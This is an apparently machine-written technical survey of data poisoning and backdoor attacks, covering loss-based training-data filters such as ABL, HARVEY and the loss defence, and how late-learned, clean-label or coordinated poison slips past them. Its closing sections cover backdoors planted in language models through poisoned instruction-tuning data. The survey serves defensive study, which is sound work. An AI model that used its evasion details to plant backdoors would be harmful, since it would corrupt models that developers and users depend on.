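# Hard-to-learn poisoned samples and the training-data filters they evade

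## Data poisoning and how filters score training data

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds harmful examples to the training set, or alters existing ones, so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker has chosen. According to the taxonomy of attacks by NIST (2025), the US standards agency, researchers described the first such attack in 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and attacks on spam filters soon followed. The problem has grown since then because developers now take training data from the open web, in amounts too large for anyone to read.

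In one family of defences, the defender trains one or more models, records how quickly, how well or how consistently they learn each example, and removes the examples with unusual records. Such a filter can work only if models learn poisoned samples differently from clean ones. A poisoned sample that models learn late, or often misclassify, may not differ in the way the filter is designed to detect.

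### Who can insert data, and what they want

Getting data into a large training set is cheap. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Some of the domain names expire, and whoever buys one can choose the pictures that later users download from it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images. They knew of no real attack of this kind on a web-scale dataset at the time, and the maintainers of six of the ten datasets they examined added integrity checks after their warning.

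The public web is again the obvious route for poisoning language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) adds a second route, the outside contractors who write examples for fine-tuning, a later and smaller stage of training, but notes that its practicality has been studied less. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that an outsider who can only add text to the pretraining corpus can plant a backdoor that survives later training on clean data, using poisoned text that makes up 0.1% of the corpus.

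Poisoning attacks have different aims. An availability attack lowers the model's overall accuracy, which the developer's ordinary tests usually reveal. A targeted attack changes the prediction on one or a few inputs. A backdoor attack plants a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a feature chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. In the standard example, the attacker pastes a small red square onto a few training images and labels them all "dog". The trained model classifies a picture of a horse correctly, but labels it "dog" when the square is added.

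*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) sets two conditions for a successful backdoor. Training on the altered set must make the model respond to the trigger, and it must leave the model's performance on ordinary inputs roughly unchanged. The second condition is why developers need filters, because a model with a successful backdoor still passes its accuracy tests.

Attackers do not always control labels. In malware detection, for example, anyone can submit a file to a shared threat database, but antivirus software assigns the label. An attacker without control of the labels can still use a clean-label attack, which alters the inputs but leaves every altered sample with its correct label. NIST considers this a more realistic threat than attacks that require control of the labels, but notes that it typically takes more poisoned samples.

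### What the defender controls

*Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) explicitly describes what most work on filters assumes about the attacker and the defender. The attacker controls only a share of the dataset. The defender gets the dataset from an unvetted source and cannot check it by hand, but controls everything about training, including the algorithm, architecture and settings. The defender may also have a small set of trusted examples, 250 in the paper's experiments. After filtering, the defender trains a new model on the remaining data.

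*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes pure data poisoning from attacks in which the attacker also controls the training process. A filter offers little protection against attackers who control training, because they could leave it out.

How much the attacker knows is harder to pin down. Alex and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't know the training details. Such an attacker can still train a surrogate model, a stand-in for the victim's unknown model, and use it to prepare poisoned samples. Attackers may also know which filter they face, so results against attackers who don't know about the filter give an optimistic estimate of how well it will work against those who do.

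### From a loss to a score

Most filters start from the loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits one example. A classifier turns an input *x* into a probability for each possible label. The cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label *y* recorded in the dataset:

$$L = -\ln p(y \mid x)$$

If a photograph in a ten-class dataset is labelled "truck", an untrained model that spreads its probability evenly gives that label a probability of 0.1, so the loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11. The loss is computed from the recorded label even if that label is wrong, so when an attacker has relabelled a horse as a dog, a model that recognises the horse incurs a high loss.

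Training usually makes many passes through the data, called epochs. Suppose that after five successive epochs the model gives "truck" the probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The losses are then 2.30, 1.61, 0.92, 0.36 and 0.11, and this sequence is the example's loss trajectory. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, compress the same history into two numbers. Confidence is the average of the probabilities that the model gives to the recorded label,

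$$\text{confidence} = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_E}{E},$$

with *p*₁ the probability after the first epoch, *p*₂ the probability after the second, and so on up to the last epoch, *E*. Variability is the standard deviation of those probabilities. The truck has a confidence of 0.46 and a variability of 0.30.

A cruder method is to record only whether the model's top answer was right. A forgetting event occurs when the model misclassifies an example it previously classified correctly. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) checked each example only when it came up in training, so their counts of these events are lower bounds. The counts were fairly stable, with an average correlation of 89% between training runs that differed only in their random seed. The model learns the truck above slowly but never forgets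 it, because its probability stays ahead once it passes the others. Across whole datasets, Toneva and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.56 between how late a model first learns an example and how often it forgets it. A filter based on forgetting will therefore flag a somewhat different set of examples from one based on how late they are learned.

Researchers describe the attack with three quantities. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that is poisoned, and the attacker's budget is the most they can poison, given as a rate or a number of samples. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's class. Alex and colleagues leave out test images that belong to that class, because classifying them correctly would count as a success even if the trigger had no effect. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy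 on ordinary test inputs.

The last two measures need adapting for language models. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a trigger that switches the output from English to German. They counted how often the output switched with the trigger and how often it stayed in English without it. The second count is their clean accuracy, so a high figure does not mean that the model's answers are good. Their work also shows why readers need the number of poisoned samples as well as the rate. The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for their smallest model and 0.00016% for their largest.

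A filter is scored by its recall, the share of poisoned samples it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of clean samples it flags by mistake. If 500 of 50,000 images are poisoned, a filter with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate removes 450 poisoned images and 2,475 clean ones, leaving 50 poisoned images in the training set. The defender can't tell from these measures whether 50 are enough for the backdoor to work, and has to train the new model and measure its attack success rate.

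### Why clean examples differ in difficulty

Clean examples vary widely in their trajectories, so an unusual trajectory doesn't by itself show that an example is poisoned. Toneva and colleagues found that 91.7% of the training images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, were never forgotten in any of five runs, compared with 31.3% in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The photographs forgotten most often had unusual features or were hard to make out.

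Wrong labels are one source of difficulty. When Toneva and colleagues randomly changed 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels, the model forgot the relabelled images most often, and it forgot every one of them at least once. Swayamdipta and colleagues saw a similar effect in text. They mapped each example by its confidence and variability. Easy-to-learn examples, which make up most of the data, have high confidence and low variability. Hard-to-learn examples have low confidence and low variability because the model consistently gets them wrong. Ambiguous examples have high variability. When the researchers flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, the relabelled examples moved towards low confidence.

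They then trained a simple detector to find wrong labels from confidence alone and ran it on the original data, with no labels flipped. Reading a sample of the results without seeing the labels, they judged 67% of the flagged examples in WinoGrande to be mislabelled or ambiguous, against 13% of the unflagged ones. In SNLI, a set of sentence pairs for testing logical inference, the figures were 76% and 4%. Low confidence therefore does help identify problem examples, but about a quarter to a third of the flagged examples had nothing wrong with them.

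Some of the rest are hard because the input is unclear, so relabelling them would not make them easy. When a model had low confidence on an SNLI example that several people had labelled, those people had often disagreed about the label.

Rare subgroups are the most awkward case for a filter, because their examples are correct and useful. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured how far a model's success on a training example depends on having seen that very example. Their memorisation score for example *i* is

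$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[h(x_i) = y_i \mid i \text{ in training}] - \Pr[h(x_i) = y_i \mid i \text{ left out}],$$

where *h* is the trained model and the probabilities run over the randomness of training. A typical photograph scores near 0, since the model would get it right anyway from similar ones. A score near 1 means that nothing else in the dataset leads the model to the label. Leaving out each example in turn would take millions of training runs, so Feldman and Zhang trained thousands of models on random 70% subsets and compared those that had seen an example with those that had not.

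About 32% of the training images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, scored 0.3 or more. High-scoring images were a mixture of atypical images, outliers and labelling mistakes. Removing that 32% still lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with about 2.6 points for removing the same number of images at random. This fits Feldman's earlier proposal that natural data has a long tail of rare subgroups, and that a model can handle some of them only by memorising the one or two representatives it has seen.

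The effect is clearest in CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Feldman and Zhang looked for memorised training images that each clearly improved the prediction on a particular test image, and found about a thousand such pairs. Without those training images, overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%, but accuracy on the matching test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. A filter that discards memorised examples would do much the same damage, and a developer who watches only overall accuracy could think the damage was small. A better statistic may not help, because in Feldman's theoretical model, useful examples from the tail can be statistically indistinguishable from outliers and mislabelled examples.

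For filters, a hard-to-learn sample is best defined broadly as one whose loss stays high until late in training or that models often get wrong. This definition covers the hard-to-learn region described by Swayamdipta and colleagues and part of their ambiguous region, which would include the slow truck.

### Two opposite assumptions about poison

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a filter has to assume something about what poison looks like, because nothing in the data alone separates a planted feature from a natural one that happens to predict a class. They pasted hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats, leaving the labels correct, and the hat then worked as a trigger that made the model more likely to label other images "cat". They also found that a tennis ball works as a trigger in the unmodified ImageNet.

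Filters that use the loss have made opposite assumptions.

| | Poison is learned faster than clean data | Poison is learned slower than clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | The trigger is a strong feature that many poisoned samples share | The trigger or the false label conflicts with the natural content of the input |
| What looks suspicious | Loss that falls unusually early | Loss that stays unusually high |
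| Clean data at risk | Very typical examples | Rare, ambiguous and mislabelled examples |
| A hard-to-learn poisoned sample | Violates the assumption and tends to escape | Fits the assumption, and is exposed unless it blends in with difficult clean data |

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) holds that models learn poisoned samples faster than clean ones, as do Khaddaj and colleagues, who assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Alex and colleagues attribute the opposite view, that models learn poisoned samples more slowly, to 2021 work by Hayase and others, which treats poisoned samples as anomalies. An earlier study had found that models were more accurate on clean samples than on poisoned ones at the start of training, which *Anti-Backdoor Learning* attributed to the study's simple patch attacks.

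Alex and colleagues tracked the losses of several kinds of poison in CIFAR-10 and found that some fell faster than those of clean images and others more slowly. Samples from Narcissus, a clean-label attack, had higher losses than clean images until the tenth epoch and lower losses after it. A filter that measures loss only once would therefore score these samples above or below clean images depending on the epoch.

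A hard-to-learn poisoned sample violates the assumption that models learn poisoned samples quickly. Its difficulty makes it easier for a high-loss filter to catch, but how much easier should depend on how many clean samples in the dataset are also hard to learn. Handwritten digits include few such samples, since nine in ten examples are never forgotten during training, while ImageNet includes many, since models memorise about a third of its images to a substantial degree.

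## Filters that look for samples learned unusually fast

The best-known filter of this kind is ABL, which Yige Li and colleagues proposed in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn, trained a small image classifier (WideResNet-16-1) on each version, and compared the average loss of poisoned and clean images. The loss of the poisoned images fell much faster in the first few epochs for all nine attacks, and for six of them it was almost zero after two epochs.

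The three slower attacks were SIG, feature collision and the latent backdoor attack. SIG is a clean-label attack that overlays wavy stripes on the image, while the other two work on the network's internal representation of an image. Models still learned the poisoned images from all three attacks faster than the clean images.

Li and colleagues give two reasons why deleting every image with a low loss after about five epochs doesn't work. First, the plotted losses are averages, so some poisoned images still have a high loss at that point, and those may be enough for the attack, since some attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. Second, if the defender waits longer, many clean images have a low loss too. ABL therefore changes the training itself to keep the losses of clean and poisoned images apart.

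### How ABL works

For the first 20 of 100 epochs, ABL replaces each example's loss *ℓ* with

$$\text{sign}(\ell - \gamma) \cdot \ell, \qquad \gamma = 0.5.$$

A loss of 0.5 means that the model gives the recorded label a probability of about 0.61. Suppose the model gives the label "truck" a probability of 0.45 for one photograph. The loss is 0.80, which is above the 0.5 threshold, so the sign is positive and training pushes the probability up as usual. For a second photograph, the probability is 0.74 and the loss is 0.30. The sign is now negative, so training minimises the negative of the loss, here −0.30. The next update therefore raises the loss and pushes the probability back down towards 0.61.

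The loss on clean images therefore tends to hover around the threshold. The loss on poisoned images should end up well below it, because it falls too fast for the reversal to counteract.

Li and colleagues checked this on BadNets, an attack that pastes a small patch onto images and relabels them. After 20 epochs of ordinary training, only 26% of the lowest-loss 1% of CIFAR-10 images were poisoned. With the threshold at 0.5, all of them were poisoned. On a 12-class subset of ImageNet, the figures were 21% and 100%.

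At the end of epoch 20, ABL isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. That is 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, so if 5,000 are poisoned, at least 4,500 stay in the training set. Deleting the 500 was not enough to remove the backdoor, and the attack success rate was still 100% when Li and colleagues trained a new model from scratch on the remaining images.

ABL uses the isolated images to unlearn the backdoor instead. It first trains on the full dataset for another 60 epochs to recover clean accuracy. In the last 20 epochs it minimises

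$$\text{average loss on the other examples} - \text{average loss on the isolated examples}.$$

Because of the minus sign, training now raises the loss on the isolated images. These images share the trigger and the target class, so the updates break the link between the two. This also removes the effect of the poisoned images that ABL never isolated. Against BadNets, the attack success rate fell to 3.04%.

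### Results and re-tests

ABL cut the average attack success rate from 97.73% to 7.69% in the original 2021 test on CIFAR-10, which used ten attacks at a 10% poisoning rate. Average clean accuracy rose from 83.55% to 84.76%.

ABL reduced the success rates of the three slower attacks to below 0.1%. The highest remaining rates were for a composite attack that mixes features of ordinary images (29.81%); Dynamic, which uses a different trigger for each image (18.46%); and Blend, which overlays a pattern on the whole image (16.23%). Models had learned Dynamic and Blend within two epochs, so how quickly they learned an attack did not predict whether it would survive. Li and colleagues suspect that Blend is hard to isolate because its trigger mixes with the background and resembles patterns in clean images.

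None of these attacks was aimed at ABL. Li and colleagues accepted that an attacker might be able to keep the losses of poisoned images high, but they knew of no way to do it without controlling the training and left the question to later work. One approach is to add cover samples, which carry the trigger but keep their correct label. This makes the trigger a less reliable sign of the target class.

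Later tests by other groups disagree widely. Chen, Wu and Zhou (2024), in *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-Time Backdoor Defense*, confirmed the original result with nine attacks, most at a 5% poisoning rate. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, found that the defense worked well on average but failed in some cases. WaNet, which slightly warps the image, succeeded 55.81% of the time on CIFAR-10, although Chen and colleagues had measured 2.23% with the same architecture and dataset. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger image collection, the Blend attack succeeded 99.99% of the time.

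The worst result comes from Alex and colleagues. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, each tested alone, the attacks' average success rate was 81.34% with the defence and 79.20% without it.

| Test on CIFAR-10 | Poisoning rate | Model | Use of the low-loss examples | Average success without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, ten attacks | 10% | WideResNet-16-1 | Unlearned | 97.73% → 7.69% |
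| *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, six attacks | 1% | WideResNet-16-1 | Unlearned | 85.42% → 4.69% |
| Chen and colleagues, nine attacks | Mostly 5% | ResNet-18 | Unlearned | 98.91% → 2.70% |
| Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025, six attacks | Mostly 10% | ResNet-18 | Unlearned | 99.99% → 11.23% |
| Alex and colleagues, seven attacks | Mostly 1% | ResNet-50 | Deleted | 79.20% → 81.34% |

The last row shows results for a different defence, which Alex and colleagues used because they found the unlearning step unstable. They deleted the 15% of examples with the lowest loss and trained a new model on the rest. Deletion has to remove nearly all the poisoned examples to work, while unlearning needs only a sample of them. In tests by Chen and colleagues, ABL's isolation step found 90.64% of the poisoned images on average. At a 5% poisoning rate, that leaves more than 200 in the training set, which can be enough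 to implant a backdoor.

The missing unlearning step can't be the whole explanation. At a 1% poisoning rate, 500 images are poisoned, and Alex and colleagues deleted 7,500. If the poisoned images had the lowest losses, the deletion would have removed all of them. But their patch attack, which resembles BadNets, succeeded 92.36% of the time, compared with 92.93% without the defence. Many of the poisoned images must therefore have had ordinary losses.

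The low poisoning rate can't explain the failure by itself. A low rate does make poison slower to learn, but the second row of the table shows that ABL worked at 1%, where it cut the success of BadNets from 99.52% to 3.01%. However, the re-test used a lower rate for one attack, Narcissus, with only 25 poisoned images, or 0.05%.

The remaining differences are in the model and the training. Alex and colleagues used a much larger network and a different optimiser (AdamW instead of stochastic gradient descent), either of which could change how quickly the model fits clean images relative to poisoned ones. They also randomly cropped and flipped the CIFAR-10 images during training, while Li and colleagues turned this off during the isolation stage. A random crop sometimes removes a trigger patch from the corner of an image, and a flip moves it to the other side, so the trigger becomes a less consistent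 signal.

The results on GTSRB, a dataset of German road sign images, fit this explanation. Alex and colleagues did not crop or flip those images, and the same procedure cut the patch attack's success rate from 90.37% to 1.97%. The average over six attacks fell from 74.41% to 45.45%, but two attacks that blend a pattern into the whole image stayed above 98%. The evidence is only suggestive, because the patch attack's poisoning rate was also higher on GTSRB, at 2%, and nobody in these tests changed one factor at a time.

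Another difference is that Alex and colleagues made the trigger for the blended attacks twice as strong in the test images as in the training images. This raises the attacks' measured success with and without a defence, and makes a weak leftover backdoor more likely to show up.

### HARVEY

Zhao and Wressnegger compared ABL with their own method, HARVEY, which also assumes that a backdoor is easier to learn than the ordinary task. HARVEY trains a model to be as badly backdoored as possible and uses it to recognise poison, whereas several earlier defences try to train a clean model and use it to recognise clean examples.

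The method scores each example with a variant of the usual loss called reverse cross-entropy. For an input *x* with recorded label *y* it comes to

$$C \cdot (1 - p(y \mid x)),$$

where *C* is a fixed constant. Unlike ordinary cross-entropy, it can't go above a known maximum, so *C*/2 is a natural place to divide the data. An example scores below *C*/2 when the model gives its label a probability above 0.5.

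HARVEY has four stages:

1. It trains an ordinary model for 20 epochs and marks the half of the dataset with the lowest scores as suspect.
2. It trains a new reference model on the suspect examples and makes it unlearn the others. It then rescores the whole dataset, marks everything below *C*/2 as suspect, and continues training on the lowest-scoring half of the suspects. It repeats this for many rounds.
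3. By now the reference model is so biased towards the target class that it also marks many clean images of that class as suspect. The reference model from the first round is less biased, and HARVEY uses it to pick these images out and return them to the clean set.
4. It trains the final model on the clean set.

The repetition works because each round raises the share of poisoned samples among the suspects. If 5,000 of 50,000 images are poisoned and all of them fall in the suspect half, the poisoning rate rises from 10% in the full dataset to 20% among the suspects. A model trained on the suspects learns the backdoor more strongly, which makes the next split more accurate. In an example with the Blend attack, the split settled after about ten rounds.

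Zhao and Wressnegger tested HARVEY against six attacks on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, mostly at a 10% poisoning rate. Attack success stayed below 2%, even for the two attacks on which ABL had done worst, WaNet (1.22%) and Blend on Tiny-ImageNet (0.07%). HARVEY found at least 98.5% of the poisoned images each time. About a third of the images it removed from CIFAR-10 were clean, but the ResNet-18 model's accuracy still averaged 93.56%, compared with 93.73% without a defence. The whole procedure took 0.95 hours on CIFAR-10, while ordinary training took 0.52.

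*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026), a later version of the paper, adds results at a 20% poisoning rate, where none of four attacks succeeded more than 1.64% of the time. It also reports that HARVEY lowered the ResNet-18 model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than 0.1 points when no data was poisoned.

The six attacks in the main experiments include subtle ones, but Zhao and Wressnegger did not choose any of them for being learned more slowly than clean data. HARVEY's first split only needs poison to be easier to learn than the median example, a much weaker requirement than being among the easiest 1%. But its design suggests that if most of a slow-to-learn attack's poison fell in the harder half, the reference model would spend its first round unlearning the backdoor it is supposed to learn, and later rounds would have little to build on.

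PIPD, a method from Chen and colleagues, relies on fast learning even less. It uses ABL's altered loss only to pick two starting groups: the 1% of examples with the lowest loss as probable poison, and the 20% with the highest loss as probably clean. It then finds the parts of the network that respond most differently to the two groups, sorts the whole dataset by those responses, and repeats the process with a larger clean group. When the researchers deliberately filled 80% of the probable-poison group with clean images, PIPD still found more than 99.7% of the poison in each of five attacks, so about 100 correctly identified samples were enough. The other poisoned samples could presumably have been slow to learn and still been caught, as long as they activated the same parts of the network.

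### Whether a strong attack must be easy to learn

Li and colleagues argue that attackers have no choice but to use poisoned samples that the model learns quickly, which would strengthen the case for all these methods. An attacker wants a high success rate from few poisoned samples, so the model has to learn the link between trigger and target class from those few samples. The link must therefore be easy to learn, which drives the loss down early. A trigger that is hard to learn would either fail or need a much higher poisoning rate. If this is right, an attacker can evade the filter only by weakening the attack.

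Their evidence is that models generally learned the more successful attacks faster. Feature collision, one of the attacks that models learned slowly, had the lowest success rate of the nine (88.52%). *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) likewise links how fast a model learns backdoor samples to how vulnerable it is.

Khaddaj and colleagues make a related argument, in which a backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. They define the strength of a feature by how much the model's output changes when the training set contains one more example with that feature:

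$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k),$$

where *g(k)* is the average output, on inputs with the feature, of models trained on exactly *k* such examples. The output here measures how firmly the model prefers the recorded label. With no poisoned samples the trigger does nothing, so *g*(0) is low. If the attack works with *p* poisoned samples, *g(p)* is high, so the output must rise steeply somewhere in between. And if some natural feature were stronger than the trigger, it would make a better trigger itself, and a defender would have no reason to look for the planted one first.

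They tested the assumption in eight CIFAR-10 settings, training 100,000 models for each. In seven of them, estimated strength separated poisoned from clean images almost perfectly. The exception was a patch attack at a 5% poisoning rate. Each model saw a random half of the data, and half of the poison was already more than the attack needed, so adding poisoned samples changed nothing and the measured strength was close to zero. When the researchers trained on random 30% subsets instead, the separation became almost perfect. The argument guarantees a steep rise somewhere between 0 and *p*, and the defender has to measure where that rise occurs.

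This definition measures a trigger's strength by how few examples are needed to teach it, regardless of how many epochs that takes. A strong trigger could therefore still be learned late in training.

Theory supports the part of the argument about poisoning rates. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, work out how strong a trigger has to be for a given share of poison in a model simple enough to solve exactly. With *π* for the poisoned share and *α* for the strength of the trigger, a model with fixed internal features needs

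$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2},$$

and a model that learns its own features, as modern networks do, needs only

$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4}.$$

An attacker who uses a hundredth of the poison therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong in the first case and about three times as strong in the second. A fainter trigger requires more poison, but the calculation describes the model at the end of training, so it doesn't show whether the model learned the trigger early or late.

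Subtle triggers have also been less effective in experiments. In *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2024) found that two attacks with fixed patches still succeeded 100% of the time at a 1% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, while Blend and WaNet succeeded less often. They say such subtle attacks are often hard to tell apart from difficult clean samples.

An attack can be learned slowly and still succeed. SIG and the latent backdoor attack were among the slowest to be learned in the tests by Li and colleagues, and both succeeded more than 99% of the time at a 10% poisoning rate. At 1%, SIG's success rate fell to 62.13%. A second clean-label attack, which models had learned quickly at 10%, also fell, to 54.39%, so SIG's drop probably has more to do with its correct labels than with how slowly models learn it.

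Those attacks were learned slowly only in comparison with other poison. Alex and colleagues provide a more direct test, because some of their poison was harder to learn than clean data. They report that an attack blending random noise into images is harder to learn at low poisoning rates, yet it succeeded 99.99% of the time at a rate of 1%. However, the trigger was twice as strong in the test images, while the argument assumes that the trigger is the same in training and in use.

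They also tracked losses in a run with all seven attacks in the dataset at once, with about 8% of the data poisoned. Samples from Narcissus and from an attack that alters an image's frequencies began with higher losses than clean images and ended with lower ones. Both attacks succeeded more than 99.9% of the time. The attack whose trigger is a single altered pixel had higher losses than clean images throughout, and it succeeded 34.97% of the time.

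So a slow start didn't weaken the attack as long as the model had learned the poison well by the end of training. The argument is right that a successful trigger must be learnable, but that doesn't mean the model will learn it early.

ABL and HARVEY both take their first measurements after 20 epochs, which may be late enough to detect samples that the model learns slowly at first, such as those from Narcissus. Alex and colleagues found that the losses of Narcissus samples dropped below those of clean images after the tenth epoch. The average loss of the single-pixel samples never dropped below that of clean images. A filter for low losses would have missed most of them at any epoch, and they still changed the model's answer on about a third of the test images that carried the trigger.

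## Filters that look for samples with high loss

A filter for low losses would have missed most of the single-pixel samples, but a filter for high losses looks for exactly that kind of poison. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, describe a simple version, which they call the loss defence. The defender takes four steps:

1. Train a model on the whole dataset, including any poison.
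2. Compute the loss of every example under that model.
3. Discard the examples with the highest loss, for instance the top 5% of each class.
4. Train a new model on the rest.

The filter relies on poisoned samples conflicting with the rest of the data. Suppose an attacker pastes a small square onto a picture of a horse and changes its label to "dog". The dataset also contains thousands of correctly labelled horses, so the loss on this picture stays high until the model learns that the square matters more than the horse.

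Poisoned samples that the model learns late keep a high loss for longer, so they spend more of training near the top of the loss ranking. This makes them easier for these filters to find, although being hard to learn helps them escape ABL.

Clean-label poison is less likely to have a high loss, because the recorded label matches the picture. It can still have a high loss if the model misclassifies the picture, but then it looks much like any other difficult example.

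### Two ways past the filter

Poison can evade the filter if its loss is as high as that of difficult clean examples, because the defender can't remove one without the other. It can also evade the filter if the model has fitted the poison before the defender measures the loss.

The invented numbers below show how much the second problem depends on timing. The easy clean sample is a clear photograph of a truck, the hard clean sample is a truck photographed from an odd angle, and the poisoned sample is the horse labelled "dog". The defender can measure the loss at any of three checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

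| Loss of each sample | After epoch 1 | After epoch 5 | After epoch 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy clean | 1.20 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Hard clean | 2.53 | 1.90 | 0.69 |
| Late-learned poisoned | 2.41 | 3.51 | 0.05 |

After one epoch the model has learned little. The hard truck and the poisoned horse both have losses near 2.30, the value for a random guess among ten classes, and the truck's happens to be higher. A defender who discards the sample with the highest loss at this point would remove the truck, which is a clean photograph, and leave the poisoned horse in the training set.

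By epoch 5 the model recognises horses. The probability it gives to "dog" has fallen from 0.09 to 0.03, so the loss on the poisoned sample has risen, and the filter now correctly removes that sample.

By epoch 20 the model has learned the trigger and gives "dog" a probability of 0.95. The truck again has the highest loss, and the poison's loss is close to that of the easy photograph. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* notes that in real data, too, some clean samples have losses similar to those of poison after training, so no fixed threshold can separate the two precisely.

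The defender doesn't know which samples are poisoned, so the losses alone don't show whether a checkpoint is too early, about right or too late. The end of training is a poor default. A model that hasn't fitted the poisoned samples by then usually hasn't learned the backdoor well either, so in most successful attacks their loss has already fallen. The single-pixel attack is a partial exception.

Even at the best checkpoint, the poison may not stand out. If an annotator had mistakenly labelled an ordinary picture of a horse "dog", its loss after five epochs would also be about 3.51, for the same reason. Removing that picture would do little harm, but correct examples from rare subgroups can have losses just as high, and the new model needs them.

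### Poison that never has a high loss

Koh and colleagues showed that poisoned samples don't need to have a high loss. They studied availability attacks, which need no trigger, mainly on linear models such as a spam classifier for the Enron email dataset.

The attacker could add 3% poisoned examples, about 124 alongside 4,137 clean ones. The defender then discarded 5% of each class, a little over 200 messages in total, so the filter could have removed all the poison. Koh and colleagues tested five filters separately. One used the loss, and the other four used different measures of how far an example lies from the rest of the data. Even under the filter that worked best against it, the strongest attack raised the classifier's error from 3% to 24%. On a set of film reviews, error rose from 12% to 29%.

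The attack succeeded because the poisoned points were coordinated. A linear classifier separates two classes with a flat boundary. If one mislabelled email lies far on the wrong side, moving the boundary to fit it would increase the loss on many clean emails. Training therefore leaves the boundary where it is, and the mislabelled email keeps a high loss. But if a hundred similar emails have the same wrong label, a single shift of the boundary reduces the loss on all of them, and this can outweigh the extra loss on clean emails.

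After the shift, the poisoned emails have low losses. Some clean emails are now on the wrong side of the boundary and have high losses, so the filter is more likely to discard clean emails than poisoned ones.

Koh and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, an attacker who can push a two-class linear model to some result with a varied set of poisoned points can do the same with copies of just two points, one per class.

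In two of their three attacks, Koh and colleagues also start from a classifier that makes many mistakes on new data but still fits most of the training set. They use only poison that this classifier fits well, so the poison will have a low loss if training ends up near that classifier. When they removed this condition from their strongest attack, the poisoned points had high losses and the loss filter limited the error to 10.0%. They point out that high-loss points would be weak even without a filter, because a model that doesn't fit them hasn't changed much.

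This poison gets past a high-loss filter because the model fits it well, which keeps its loss low. It is not hard to learn, so it is no evidence that being learned late helps an attacker evade such a filter.

The attack also assumed that the attacker knew the clean data, the test set and the defender's training procedure. Knowing the test set mattered least for the strongest attack, which still caused an error of 19.0% without it. Knowing the training procedure mattered more. When the defender made only one pass over the data, or used a loss function the attacker did not expect, the loss filter greatly reduced the damage, but the other four filters did not.

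An advantage of filtering by loss is that the score depends on the defender's own model. Poison that has a low loss under the attacker's surrogate can have a high loss under that model, so the defender gains something by keeping the training settings private.

### Language models and the choice of checkpoint

High-loss filtering looked promising for language models in 2023. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on roughly 5,000 examples from ten sentiment and toxicity datasets. They included 100 negative texts that mentioned James Bond and were labeled as positive. After ten epochs, the model mistook 92.8% of negative texts that mentioned James Bond for positive ones, on tasks it had not been trained on.

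A high-loss filter was well suited to catching this poison. The labels were wrong, and Wan and colleagues had chosen texts that a surrogate model classified as clearly negative. The poisoned model also learned the poison later than the clean data, since its accuracy on ordinary texts rose much faster than the attack's success rate.

Ranking the examples by loss after two epochs of training put half of the poison in the top 6.3%, which is about 315 examples, 50 of them poisoned. After these were removed, the 50 poisoned examples that remained were enough to make the retrained model misread 35.2% of the James Bond texts. Its accuracy on ordinary validation data was 3.0% lower.

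Because the model took so long to learn the poison, stopping training early worked about as well as filtering. After two epochs, the model misclassified 21.4% of the James Bond texts, and its accuracy was 4.5% lower. Training for all ten epochs at a tenth of the usual learning rate did worse on both measures, with 29.9% of those texts misclassified and accuracy 8.0% lower.

Wan and colleagues warned that the filter is very sensitive to the checkpoint used to compute the loss. With the model before any fine-tuning, they had to discard 22.4% of the data to catch half of the poison. With the model after six epochs, they had to discard 53.2%, which is no better than discarding examples at random, since that would catch half of the poison by removing 50% of the data.

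They reported the filter's results only for mislabelled poison. Their clean-label version used marginally positive texts that were correctly labelled as positive but that the surrogate model classified as negative. With 100 such examples, the model misclassified 55.6% of the test texts. This poison should be harder to separate from clean data, because ambiguous texts with correct labels are common in any collection of reviews.

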